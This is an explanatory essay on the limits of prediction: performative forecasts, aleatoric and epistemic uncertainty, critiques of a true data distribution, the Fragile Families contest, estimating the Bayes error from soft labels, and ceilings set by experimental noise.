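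This is a hard case for the benchmark because each model produces its own f(y|x), so there is no single one to aim at. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a "distribution map", a function that takes a model's parameters and returns the distribution of the data after the model goes into use.

Suppose drivers see the forecast probability q that an attempt will fail, and give up sooner at the door when it is high, so that attempts at an address fail with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. The firm starts with a forecast of 0.3, and 34% of attempts fail. It retrains and forecasts 0.34, and about 37% fail. After many rounds the forecast settles at 0.5, and half of the attempts fail. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls such a forecast performatively stable, meaning that it is the best forecast for the data it produces. The firm could not find an error in it by checking it against its own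 data.

It is also the worst constant forecast the firm could choose. The expected Brier score of a forecast q, on the outcomes that q itself produces, is

(0.1 + 0.8q)(1 − q)² + (0.9 − 0.8q)q² = 0.1 + 0.6q − 0.6q²

This is highest at q = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves more generally that, for some strengths of the effect, methods that look for stable points converge to the model with the highest risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) examines whether predictors that look accurate on data they have shaped have any value.

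*Performative Prediction* proposes another goal, the performative optimum, which is the model with the lowest risk on the data it produces. This example has two, a forecast of 0 and a forecast of 1. Both score 0.1, although 10% of attempts fail under the first and 90% under the second, so neither forecast matches the failure rate it produces. The score alone gives the firm no reason to prefer the forecast of 0, which gets more parcels delivered.

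The ordinary benchmark applies again if the firm hides the forecast from its drivers, but then the forecast cannot help them. Otherwise the firm can treat the forecast as another input and learn how often attempts fail for each value that drivers see. It cannot learn this from logs with a single forecast per address, so it would have to vary the forecasts on purpose. If it showed drivers 0.2 or 0.6 at random, 26% and 58% of attempts would fail, respectively. If the firm also knew that the failure rate was a linear function of the forecast, those two figures would determine the line.

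## Is there one true conditional distribution?

When forecasts change the outcomes they predict, the firm has no single f(y|x) to estimate. Some critics think that even an ordinary data set has no true conditional distribution. The proof that no predictor can beat f(y|x) depends on three assumptions that can be questioned: that one fixed distribution generates past and future cases, that someone has already chosen the inputs, and that the same x can occur again.

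### A die and its inputs

Someone who knows nothing about a throw of a fair die can do no better than to give each face a probability of 1/6. The input x is empty, and the lowest possible expected log loss is log 6, or 1.79 nats. Suppose a camera films the die as it leaves the hand, and its measurements narrow the result to two equally likely faces. Given those measurements, the lowest possible loss is log 2, or 0.69 nats. A perfect record of the die's position, speed and spin, and of the table it lands on, would determine the result, and the lowest possible loss would be zero.

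All three limits are correct for the same throw. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on the list of inputs as well as on the die. Once the inputs are chosen, it doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Among throws with the same camera measurements, each of the two faces comes up about half the time.

Dice seem inherently random because useful extra information about a roll is so hard to get. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, point out that casinos offer roulette for this reason. But the odds are stable only while players lack such information, and the mathematician Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, beat casinos at roulette with home-made devices.

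In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature, and for which nothing would be uncertain. Quantum mechanics may rule this out, although Höltgen and Williamson note that some interpretations of it are deterministic. They also think the question is irrelevant to machine learning, because nobody has access to the complete state of the world. *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) describes theoretical systems whose future even such an intellect could not work out. If such a system is deterministic, its aleatoric uncertainty given the full state is still zero, because the state fixes the outcome even though no calculation can determine it.

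So the physics of a problem does not determine where to stop adding inputs. A courier firm that knew the timing of every traffic light on the route could predict delivery times with less error than is possible from distance and weather alone.

### Do the two labels still help?

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen let the modeller decide which uncertainties to call aleatoric and which epistemic. They think the labels are useful even if better inputs can always turn aleatoric uncertainty into something a model can predict, because the labels mark the uncertainties that further work could reduce and because epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on each other.

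Suppose a plant has three backup pumps and fails only if all three do. An engineer puts each pump's chance of failing at 0.1. If this is a known frequency and the pumps fail independently, all three fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. But suppose the 0.1 is an average over two equally likely possibilities, a sound design whose pumps never fail and a flawed one whose pumps each fail 20% of the time. The pumps share a design, so the probability that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.004, four times as high.

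Engineers still take the distinction seriously. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) say that modelling both kinds of uncertainty accurately is critical. A report from PNNL, a US national laboratory, mentions the view that an ambiguous label doesn't matter if it doesn't change what decision-makers learn from a study. For the pumps, the label would change what they learn.

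Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who has to decide at once. Suppose the firm must choose today between the door and the £1.20 locker, and a failed delivery costs £6. It should choose the locker whether it knows that the recipient is out 30% of the time or thinks the rate at this address is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. The source matters if the firm can wait and find out the rate first. It would then try the door at 10%, for an expected £0.60, and use the locker at 50%. The average cost would be £0.90, so finding out the rate would save an average of £0.30 a parcel. If the firm already knows that the rate is 30%, waiting to learn it saves nothing.

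Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that this question about learning matters, but they object in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that "aleatoric" has too many meanings. Four of them apply to a gambler who practises with a loaded die that shows six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time. The first is the entropy of these throws, 1.50 nats. The second is the entropy of the gambler's model after unlimited practice. The model assumes that opposite faces are equally likely, so it gives 1 and 6 a probability of 0.3 each and the other faces 0.1 each, for an entropy of 1.64 nats. The third is the entropy of the fair die that the casino then uses, 1.79 nats. The fourth is the model's own estimate, after only ten practice throws, of the uncertainty that more practice won't remove, which could be far from the other three.

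Their remedy is to start from the decision and its loss. Uncertainty is then the lowest expected loss under one's current beliefs, which is the variance for squared error and the entropy for log loss. A "Bayes-optimal" action is the best one *given those beliefs*, even if they are wrong. The gambler who bets in the casino using the practised model is Bayes-optimal in this sense, even though the expected log loss is 1.94 nats and 1.79 is possible. The benchmark set by f(y|x) is 1.79, which depends on the casino's die and not on the gambler. The objection doesn't undermine a limit defined by f(y|x), but it does mean that anyone who quotes such a limit has to say which inputs and whose cases it refers to.

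### No true distribution over people

Höltgen and Williamson (2024, revised 2026) go further. They accept a data-generating distribution as a useful idealisation for gambling devices and pseudo-random number generators, but argue that researchers should not assume one, even as an idealisation, when making predictions about people.

The obvious candidate for a true distribution is the set of frequencies found by recording everybody, but these depend on who counts as "everybody". For example, consider the probability that a person in the US with attributes x will commit a crime within a year. If only a few people have these attributes, their crime rate over ten years may be quite different from their rate over twenty, and the problem doesn't determine which period is right.

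Their main example is a bank with millions of customers, only three of whom have a certain combination of very high income and other favourable attributes. Two of the three happen to default, so the true frequency of default for this x is 2/3. One more such customer who repays would make it 1/2. Höltgen and Williamson say that the bank cannot learn such a number and shouldn't want to, since using it would mean refusing loans to people with excellent profiles. The bank wants a pattern that holds across many customers.

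They also offer evidence from US census data on income. They trained pairs of models, one on data from 2017 and the other on data from 2014 to 2017, and compared their predictions for 2018 in the four largest states. For one well-tuned type of model, the two models' predictions differed by at least 10% for about a tenth of people, although the models were about equally accurate.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Two models trained on different samples from a single fixed distribution would also disagree, and they could still be equally accurate, because moderate errors in a probability raise the Brier score only slightly. If a person's true probability is 0.5 and the models predict 0.4 and 0.6, each has an excess Brier score of only 0.01. The same arithmetic somewhat weakens the evidence from other cited results, in which near-optimal models for credit default, rearrest and medical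 diagnosis gave the same person probabilities 20 to 40 points apart.

A more telling finding of theirs is that models trained on the 2014 income data were less accurate on each later year's data, so the distribution cannot have been fixed. A defender of the true distribution can answer that each year has its own f(y|x), with a distribution shift in between. Höltgen and Williamson reply that if each conditional probability rests on two or three people, the shift between years can be almost anything. If the distribution can depend on the year, it could equally depend on the day.

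The conditional distribution also depends on the choice of inputs. A person's risk of lung cancer is usually the share of similar people who get the disease, and that share depends on whether people are matched on age, smoking, diet and country. Matching on enough attributes leaves only one person in the group. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the group the reference class problem.

### An urn instead of a distribution

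Patterns learned from data about people often hold for new cases. A stable distribution would explain this, but Höltgen and Williamson show that a finite population can also explain much of it. For example, somebody might draw l cases without replacement from an urn of l + k cases to use as a training set, leaving the other k to predict.

Their theorem counts draws. Call a draw bad if some rule in the model family has an error rate on the remaining cases that differs from its training error rate by more than ε. If k ≥ l > 2/ε, the share of bad draws is less than

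9 · (2l)^h / h! · exp(−ε²l/4)

Here h is the VC dimension, which measures the family's flexibility as the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose the firm's rules all have the form "answer 'out' beyond a certain distance", for which h = 1. With 30,000 visits in the training set and at least as many left in the urn, fewer than 0.4% of draws are bad for ε = 0.05. The calculation only counts the ways to draw the training set and involves no probabilities.

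But the firm gets only one draw, determined by when the training visits took place. If they all took place in a wet autumn, that draw may well be among the bad ones. To rely on the theorem, the firm has to assume that its draw is not exceptional. Höltgen and Williamson note that treating every draw as equally probable would be an additional assumption. The theorem replaces an assumption about a distribution with one about how past cases relate to future ones. The new assumption is at least about actual parcels, and the firm can partly check it by comparing one season's records with another's.

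The theorem also concerns the gap between training error and later error, and gives no lower limit on the error itself. We can get a lower limit from the urn by defining f(y|x) as the actual frequencies among the cases in it. Suppose the urn holds m parcels to the example address, with times that vary as before. The best single prediction for them is their average time, and its squared error is on average 0.40 × (1 − 1/m), which is 0.396 for a hundred parcels, 0.20 for two and zero for one.

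The limit falls because each parcel's own delivery time is part of the average that predicts it. If the firm records distance to the centimetre and dispatch time to the second, no two parcels share an x. Every conditional distribution is then a single point, and the limit for the whole population is zero. The arithmetic is correct, but no forecaster could get close to that limit, because the average for tomorrow's parcel is that parcel's own delivery time, which isn't known in advance.

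### Grouping and smoothness

The firm can make x recur by rounding it. Suppose it has 10,000 parcels spread evenly over distances of up to 10 kilometres, the variance is 0.40 at every distance, and the average time rises by 0.1 hours per kilometre. It sorts the parcels into distance bands and predicts each band's average:

| Width of band | Parcels per band | Average squared error within bands |
|---|---|---|
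| 10 km | 10,000 | 0.483 |
| 1 km | 1,000 | 0.400 |
| 100 m | 100 | 0.396 |
| 10 m | 10 | 0.360 |
| 1 m | 1 | 0 |

With one wide band, the error includes differences between near and far addresses. With very narrow bands, it falls towards zero. At intermediate widths, a tenfold change hardly alters the error. The firm needs this plateau so that "the limit given distance is 0.40" can summarise a range of reasonable groupings, none of which is the single correct one.

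The plateau exists because parcels to neighbouring addresses take about the same time on average. Statisticians call this a smoothness assumption. It concerns the average that each address would have if many more parcels went there, not the recorded times, which may be 2 hours for one house and 3 for the house next door. Those extra parcels are not in the urn, so the assumption again relies on a hypothetical distribution.

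One can avoid this by comparing forecasters only with a fixed family of rules. The lowest error that any rule in the family achieves on the urn is well defined without a distribution, and the theorem applies to it. But a forecaster using a better family could beat it. A finite population can therefore give a limit of zero that nobody can approach, or a limit that holds only for a chosen family. To claim that no model of any kind can do better on average, one needs something like f(y|x).

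Grouping people gets harder as inputs are added. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 groups and thirty make about a billion, so the groups may shrink to single people before any plateau appears. Höltgen and Williamson conclude that model builders should openly justify their choice of inputs as suited to the task.

### A model judged by its use

Defenders of the true distribution can accept nearly all of this. Physicists calculate with frictionless planes, which don't exist either. On this view f(y|x) is itself a model, judged by whether calculations based on it come out right. The firm can use it to work out how much missing logs will distort an absence rate, or how many test deliveries it needs to tell a 25% error rate from a 30% one.

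Höltgen and Williamson anticipate this reply ("all models are wrong, so what?") and answer it by listing harms, including false authority. The Austrian public employment service defended a model for allocating job training by claiming that it followed "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". If there are no such chances, a low average loss doesn't excuse the designers from justifying their choices.

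Trained models can often be made fairer without becoming less accurate, because they are usually some way from optimal. People often assume otherwise because theorists have proved that a fairness constraint lowers the accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier. Höltgen and Williamson reproduce experiments on three large data sets in which leaving out an attribute such as sex or race reduced the disparity between groups by 15–80% and hardly changed accuracy, which sometimes even improved.

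They also think that a belief in true individual risks makes people overrate interventions aimed at individuals. A study of a Wisconsin programme that used machine learning to prevent high school dropout concluded that overcoming differences between school districts would do more than identifying at-risk students within each school.

These are good reasons to be careful, but the problems come mostly from believing in the distribution rather than from using it as a model. The Austrian agency could have reported what share of past jobseekers with the same recorded attributes found work, and it would have lost only some apparent authority. Anyone who defends the distribution because it is useful must also accept that it sometimes fails. In the census data, a fixed f(y|x) may be a serviceable model for a year and a poor one for five. Höltgen and Williamson do not want to abolish the framework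 everywhere, and they suggest that many languages may be stable enough for it. Both sides could agree to ask, for each application, how stable the frequencies are.

### Predicting children's lives

Researchers have argued over the same question with real data about families. The Fragile Families study followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest that used the study's data. Teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9, and six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. They had to predict the outcomes for the rest. The outcomes included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted.

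The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them by R², which is 0 for predicting the average of the training data and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression did only slightly worse with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it.

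A low R² is weaker evidence of a poor model when the outcome is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that layoff occurred in 21% of the training data, job training in 23% and eviction in 6%, and notes that such differences make R² hard to compare across outcomes. Suppose half the families have a 2% risk of eviction and the other half a 10% risk. A forecaster who knew every family's true risk would have an R² of only 0.03, even though one group's risk is five times the other's.

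The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than the best of them was to the truth. This could have happened because they all came close to f(y|x), or because 2,121 training families were too few for anyone to find the more complicated patterns. The best R² for grades was 0.19, which suggests that at most about 81% of the variance was unpredictable from these inputs, and the true figure could be much lower. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) interprets the contest as evidence of "structural constraints" on predicting lives. Salganik and colleagues themselves say that it provides direct evidence about six outcomes in one study of one group of people.

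### Forty families

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They deliberately chose many children whose grades were far from the best model's predictions, and the lead interviewer in each case didn't know the grades. They call the average of σ²(x) the irreducible error and the excess risk the learning error. Irreducible error exists when "observationally identical" children, those with the same values on all the inputs, get different grades.

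"The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks" describes three sources of irreducible error. The first is events that happened after the inputs were collected. Bella (a pseudonym) began to struggle at school after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games there. The second is facts that existed by age 9 but that nobody had recorded, such as the neighbour and grandparents who kept Lola in school (predicted 3.04, actual 3.75). The third is measurements that were too coarse. Hennessey, who physically fought with her mother, described their relationship as "not very close", the lowest option. Her predicted average was 2.71 and her actual average was 1.25.

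These stories show how irreducible error can arise, but not how much of it there is. Almost any child's grades would make sense in hindsight after a long interview, and 40 families are too few to show how often children who lose a parent do as well as predicted. Lundberg and colleagues write only that such events "may have caused" the differences. They also did not find a small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

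Their definition has the same problem as the urn. If each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Almost certainly, no two of the 4,242 families had the same values for every variable, so each group contains one family and has zero variance. An earlier version of the paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), addresses this by averaging over an infinite population. The irreducible error therefore refers to families who might have existed, and its size depends on how the researcher imagines them.

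Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to the word "irreducible" because they argue that error is only ever irreducible relative to a given set of information. An outcome nobody can predict from one set of variables may be easy to predict from another. They separate error caused by an imperfect model, poor measurement of the output, and poor or missing inputs from aleatoric error, which is what remains after perfecting all three. They fear that carelessly calling lives unpredictable will discourage policies that could help people, and they cite newer work with administrative records and children's essays that is beginning to reach high accuracy.

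Lundberg and colleagues agree with Yan and Rahal that the features and the outcome fix the irreducible error, and that changing the task can reduce it. But Lundberg and colleagues think that low predictability will be the norm for predictions from long-running surveys, while Yan and Rahal think that nobody can say whether it will be.

The interviews suggest a way to narrow the gap. A forecast made when a child is 9 can use only what someone could have measured by then. A better survey might have asked about Lola's grandparents and Hennessey's fights, but no survey at age 9 could record the later death of Bella's father. Data from age 9 would help there only if the death was foreseeable. The error of the best forecast from everything measurable by age 9 would therefore depend on the cutoff date, not on which questions a survey asked. That error would probably be well below the errors in the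 contest, but above zero. Yan and Rahal make a similar point about elections, where a person's next vote is easier to predict than their vote three elections later.

Nobody knows where that limit is. No two families gave the same 12,942 answers, so we can't measure the spread among repeated cases. The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, where Yan and Rahal work, summarises their position as the claim that in open and dynamic systems we can never know whether improvements are possible. That is too strong as a general rule, because we can measure the spread when there are few inputs and the same x comes up many times under stable conditions, as with the parcels.

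## Estimating the limit from data

Most data sets have no repeated inputs, so we cannot determine the limit from their input-output pairs unless we assume something about how the data were generated.

### Why pairs are not enough

Suppose the firm has logged 1,000 visits, all at different distances, and the recipient was out on 30% of them. The recipient at every distance may be out with probability 0.3, in which case the Bayes error is 0.3. Or the recipient may always be out at a randomly scattered 30% of distances and always in at the rest. The Bayes error is then zero, because someone who knew which distances those were would never be wrong.

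As long as no distance repeats, the two explanations produce logs that look exactly alike. Any estimate L̂ of the Bayes error that the firm calculates from its logs therefore has the same distribution under both. It cannot be close to 0.3 and close to 0 at once, so

E|L̂ − 0.3| + E|L̂ − 0| ≥ 0.3

and under at least one explanation the estimate is off by 0.15 or more on average. This holds for every method of calculating L̂.

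Repeated distances would show which explanation is right. If there were a million equally common distances, 10,000 visits would include about 50 pairs at the same distance. The outcomes would differ in about 42% of these pairs under the first explanation and in none under the second. But with exact distances, the firm might never see the same distance twice.

Estimators that use only input-output pairs get around this by treating close neighbours as repeats. They usually assume that the distribution is smooth or that its density stays within bounds, as Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) note in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*. Even if neighbours are as good as repeats, a single disagreement rate is consistent with a range of Bayes errors. If neighbours disagree 42% of the time, the Bayes error could be 30%, if every recipient is out with probability 0.3, or 42%, if 84% of recipients are as unpredictable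 as a coin toss and the rest are entirely predictable.

A trained classifier's true error rate gives an upper bound on the Bayes error. Another approach is to estimate the Bayes error from the classifier's own probabilities, assuming they are correct. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, tried this on four simulated problems with known Bayes error. On three of them the estimate tended to be too low, which they attributed to the overconfidence of neural networks.

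### Soft labels

Writing η for P(Y=1|x), the formula for the Bayes error with two classes is

Bayes error = E[min(η, 1 − η)]

Ishida and colleagues estimate the limit by averaging min(η, 1 − η) over a sample of cases with soft labels. The method needs no trained model and doesn't use x, so a hospital could apply it to its doctors' stated probabilities without releasing patient records. With 10,000 exact soft labels, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.007 of the true value.

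Exact soft labels are rarely available. The usual substitute is to ask several people to label each case and use the share who chose class 1. This makes the estimate too low. A single annotator gives a share of 0 or 1, so the smaller share is always 0 and every task looks perfectly predictable. The table gives the average of the smaller share for three kinds of case:

| Annotators per case | η = 0.1 | η = 0.3 | η = 0.5 |
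|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.288 | 0.377 |
| 50 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.444 |
| Correct value | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The shortfall comes from cases in which most annotators happen to choose the less likely label. With 50 annotators this almost never happens at η = 0.3, but cases with η near one half still look more predictable than they are. Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimate is never too high on average. For m annotators, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m when η is far from one half, and to 1/√m when η is close to it.

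Ishida and colleagues show that the bias disappears if we also know which class is more probable in each case. One label per case is then enough, because the estimate is the share of labels that disagree with the more probable class. But anyone who knows the more probable class in every case has the Bayes-optimal classifier, and this estimate is its test error.

### The photographs that annotators saw shrunken

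In Ishida and colleagues' main test of the method, a neural network's error was below the estimated limit, an impossible result. The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, that researchers use to test image classifiers. Another data set, CIFAR-10H, adds 47 to 63 new human labels for each of the 10,000 test images. Ishida and colleagues merged the ten classes into two in four different ways and estimated the Bayes error from the share of labels in each merged class. The network, a Vision Transformer, had a test error below the estimate in all four versions. In the version that separates animals from vehicles, Ushio and colleagues put its error at 0.05%, or five mistakes in 10,000 images.

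Ishida and colleagues first suspected the test set, which contains copies and near-copies of training images. The error rose slightly on a version with the copies replaced and much more on a newly collected test set. Even on the new set, the error was below the estimated limit, so the estimate looked wrong.

The explanation was that the shares of CIFAR-10H annotators choosing each class describe a different conditional distribution from the one that produced the CIFAR-10 test labels. The CIFAR-10 images came from web searches for each class by name, and were shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels before people removed the wrong ones. The labels therefore largely reflect the full-size images. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten classes, so they were less sure.

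Lost detail explains only part of the annotators' disagreement, because the network worked from the shrunken images too. If it could name the original class almost every time, the pixels must still have contained the information, even though people couldn't always make it out. The disagreement therefore shows how predictable the annotators' answers are, not how predictable the original class is.

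Ishida and colleagues then scored the network against labels drawn at random from the annotators' answers. If 80% of annotators say "cat", a network that says "cat" is now wrong 20% of the time. The network's error matched the estimated limit or slightly exceeded it, and they concluded that it had reached, or nearly reached, the Bayes error for CIFAR-10H. However, no classifier could have gone below the limit in this comparison, except through chance in the draw, because the limit and the network's error both come from the same shares of annotators' answers. The lowest expected error on each image is the smaller share, so a classifier reaches the limit by agreeing with the majority on every image.

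The case also affects how much the bias matters. Ushio and colleagues evaluate Ishida and colleagues' theoretical bound on the bias at 0.557 for this data set, although the formula as Ishida and colleagues printed it gives about 0.415. Both figures are too large to be useful for an error rate that cannot exceed 0.5. Ushio and colleagues' own bound is 0.00276, about 200 times tighter than 0.557. It relies on a cap on the Bayes error, for which they use the network's error rate of 0.05%. But the network achieved that rate on the original labels, and the Bayes error for the annotators' labels is higher. If it were as high as 0.5%, their formula would give 0.0095, which is still far better than the old bound but almost twice the quantity being estimated.

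Ishida and colleagues also collected new labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes. They estimated the lowest possible error at 3.48%. An ordinary network had an error of 3.85% against labels drawn from the annotators' answers, so a better network could lower the error only slightly.

### Repairing distorted soft labels

Ushio and colleagues show how to use distorted soft labels, provided that these rank the cases correctly and that each case also has one ordinary label from the distribution of interest. For CIFAR-10, the soft labels are the shares of annotators who chose each class, and the ordinary labels are the dataset's original ones.

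Suppose a driver rates how likely each of eight recipients is to be out, and the firm records what happens. From the lowest rating to the highest, with 1 for "out", the outcomes are

0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1

Isotonic calibration replaces these outcomes with the non-decreasing sequence closest to them in squared error. The third outcome is higher than the two after it, so the method replaces all three with their average, 1/3. The result is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1, 1, and the estimated Bayes error is 3 × (1/3) / 8 = 0.125. Only the order of the driver's numbers affects the estimate. With eight cases the estimate is very rough. Ushio and colleagues prove that it approaches the true value as cases accumulate, but halving the main term in their error bound takes eight times as many cases, versus four times for exact soft labels.

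Calibrated soft labels are not enough to estimate the Bayes error accurately, because cases that share a label can still have different true probabilities. If a method gives 0.55 to two equally common addresses with true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, the estimated Bayes error is 0.45 instead of 0.25. The estimate is always too high when cases with true probabilities on opposite sides of one half share a label.

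On CIFAR-10, all the calibration methods that Ushio and colleagues tried gave far more plausible estimates than the raw shares. On Fashion-MNIST, a method that sorts the cases into 25 groups gave a limit well above the error of a network they had trained. Apart from sampling error, a correct limit cannot exceed a network's error. In simulations with underconfident annotators, adding annotators made the uncorrected estimate worse, because the downward bias from having few annotators had offset part of the distortion.

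The assumption about ranking may be wrong for photographs. Shrinking confuses people more with some pictures than with others, so it may well change the order of the cases. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, which also uses isotonic calibration, lists distortions that depend arbitrarily on the individual case as outside the scope of its method.

Both groups also applied their methods to peer review at ICLR, the machine-learning conference. The soft label was the reviewers' average score, weighted by their confidence, and the outcome was whether the conference accepted the paper. Ishida and colleagues' estimates of the limit ranged from 6.8% for 2017 to 9.6% for 2022. These estimates measure how well the scores can predict the decisions. Someone who had also read the papers and the discussions might predict the decisions better, and the limit for that person would be lower. Ushio and colleagues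 describe the limit as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one, but this reads too much into it, because the data don't show which papers were good.

### Balanced error and ranking

The error rate is not very informative when one class is rare. If recipients are out 1% of the time, a model that always predicts "in" is 99% accurate. Balanced error and AUC (area under the curve) are common alternatives in such cases. Balanced error is the average of the error rate among the true 1s and the error rate among the true 0s. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen 0, with ties counting one half.

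*Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* extends the soft-label method to the best achievable value of each. Let θ be the overall share of 1s. To minimise the balanced error, one should answer 1 when η is at least θ, not one half, and the best achievable value is

½ · E[min(η/θ, (1 − η)/(1 − θ))]

In the calibration example, the two equally common addresses have absence probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, so θ is 0.3. Always answering "in" achieves the Bayes error of 0.3, but its balanced error is 0.5, no better than guessing. Answering "out" at the second address lowers the balanced error to 0.26, the best possible. Ranking visits by their true absence probabilities achieves the best possible AUC, 0.74.

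Both formulas divide by θ, which the researcher usually has to estimate too, and the error bounds grow as one class becomes rarer. In a simulation with 10,000 cases and a θ of 0.2, the recalibrated estimates were close to the true limits. Estimates from the distorted soft labels were off by about ten times the width of the confidence interval.

### Testing an estimator by adding noise

Nobody knows the true limit for a real data set, so nobody can check an estimator against it directly. FeeBee, a test that Renggli and colleagues proposed in 2021 and that Ushio and colleagues use, checks whether the estimate responds correctly to extra noise. The tester replaces a share ρ of the labels with coin tosses. This raises the Bayes error from L to

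ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)L

If the best known classifier is wrong 4% of the time, L is between 0 and 4%. With half the labels replaced, the new limit must be between 25% and 27%, and with nine tenths replaced, between 45% and 45.4%. An estimator that always reported 3% would be within the range on the original data but far below it on the noisy versions. The FeeBee score is the average distance by which the estimates fall outside the permitted range.

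On CIFAR-10, isotonic calibration scored 0.003 and beta calibration, which fits a curve with three parameters, scored 0.024. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits a simpler curve, were among the best on most of the six data sets. Even 0.003 is six times the Vision Transformer's error rate on CIFAR-10, so these methods are too coarse to show whether the network has reached the limit.

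FeeBee would give a perfect score to an estimator that always returned ρ/2, as if the original labels were perfectly predictable. The test can detect an estimator that responds wrongly to noise, but it cannot determine where between 0 and 4% the original limit lies.

### Measuring the same thing twice

Unlike the firm, which cannot deliver the same parcel twice, a chemist can estimate measurement error by measuring the same compound twice. If the errors of the two measurements are independent with variance s², their difference has variance 2s². So if repeats typically differ by 0.6 units, the standard error of a single measurement is 0.6/√2 = 0.42, and even a model that predicts the true value exactly will miss the next measurement by about that much.

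Crusius, Cipcigan and Biggin (2024), in *Are we fitting data or noise?*, used this idea to calculate ceilings for nine data sets from drug discovery, chemistry and materials science. They added random noise of the size of the experimental error to the recorded values, then scored the noisy values against the originals as if they were predictions. This gives the score of a perfect model. For a more realistic ceiling, they assumed that the model's own error was as large as the experimental error. Here are six of the nine comparisons:

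| What the model predicts | Measure | Best model | Perfect model | Realistic ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a compound inhibits the enzyme BACE-1 | AUC | 0.86 | 0.84 | not defined |
| Passage through gut cells (Caco-2) | Mean absolute error | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Passage of ring-shaped molecules through an artificial membrane | R² | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Yield of a chemical reaction | R² | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
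| Lipophilicity (preference for fat over water) | Mean absolute error | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| How strongly a compound inhibits BACE-1 | Root mean squared error | 1.32 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

The first three models do better than a perfect model should, and the fourth exceeds the realistic ceiling. Crusius and colleagues warn that these models may be fitting noise.

The BACE-1 result has a simpler explanation. Crusius and colleagues calculated that ceiling by comparing yes-or-no labels with noisy yes-or-no labels, but graded scores can reach a higher AUC. Suppose four equally common groups have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The best yes-or-no answers have an AUC of 0.75, while the true probabilities have an AUC of 0.825 because they also rank cases that get the same answer. A model with graded scores can therefore exceed 0.84 without fitting any noise.

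The Caco-2 limit depends on a standard error of 0.42 from a study of ten compounds in seven laboratories. A perfect model's mean absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard error, so a standard error of 0.34 would lower the limit to 0.27, the mean absolute error of the actual model. That would still require the actual model to be perfect, so something else is probably wrong as well.

For the ring-shaped molecules, Crusius and colleagues note that the developers split the data at random, so similar molecules may be in both the training and test sets. That would make the test easier but would not help a model predict the random error in a new measurement, unless training and test measurements shared errors, for example because they came from the same batch. A slight overestimate of the experimental error seems a more likely reason that the model scored 0.81, above the ceiling of 0.80.

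A few measurements can greatly change an estimate of experimental error. For lipophilicity, the estimate of 0.34 comes from 22 compounds. Six of them had values outside the range the test can measure, and excluding them cuts the estimate to 0.16. The estimated limit on the mean absolute error would then fall from 0.27 to about 0.13, leaving much more room for better models.

Collecting more compounds makes the estimate of the ceiling more precise but doesn't raise the ceiling. A wider range of values does raise it when performance is measured by correlation. With an experimental error of 0.69, the ceiling is 0.95 for a data set spanning 9.75 units and 0.89 for one spanning 6 units. Crusius and colleagues recommend keeping the most precise measurements for the test set. A model trained on noisy values can predict the true values better than one would expect from its training data, but this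 can only be detected with a precise test set.

### Learning curves and irreducible loss

For language models, researchers have tried to read the limit off a curve. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, and developers train it on log loss. The lowest possible loss is therefore the conditional entropy of the next token. As models grow, the loss falls by smaller and smaller amounts, and researchers fit a formula such as

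loss = E + A / N^α

where N is the size of the model or of its training data. The second term shrinks towards zero as N grows, so E is the loss that would remain, and researchers call it the irreducible loss. Ishida and colleagues cite an early example from 2020, in which Henighan and colleagues separated reducible from irreducible error in the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues had described that year.

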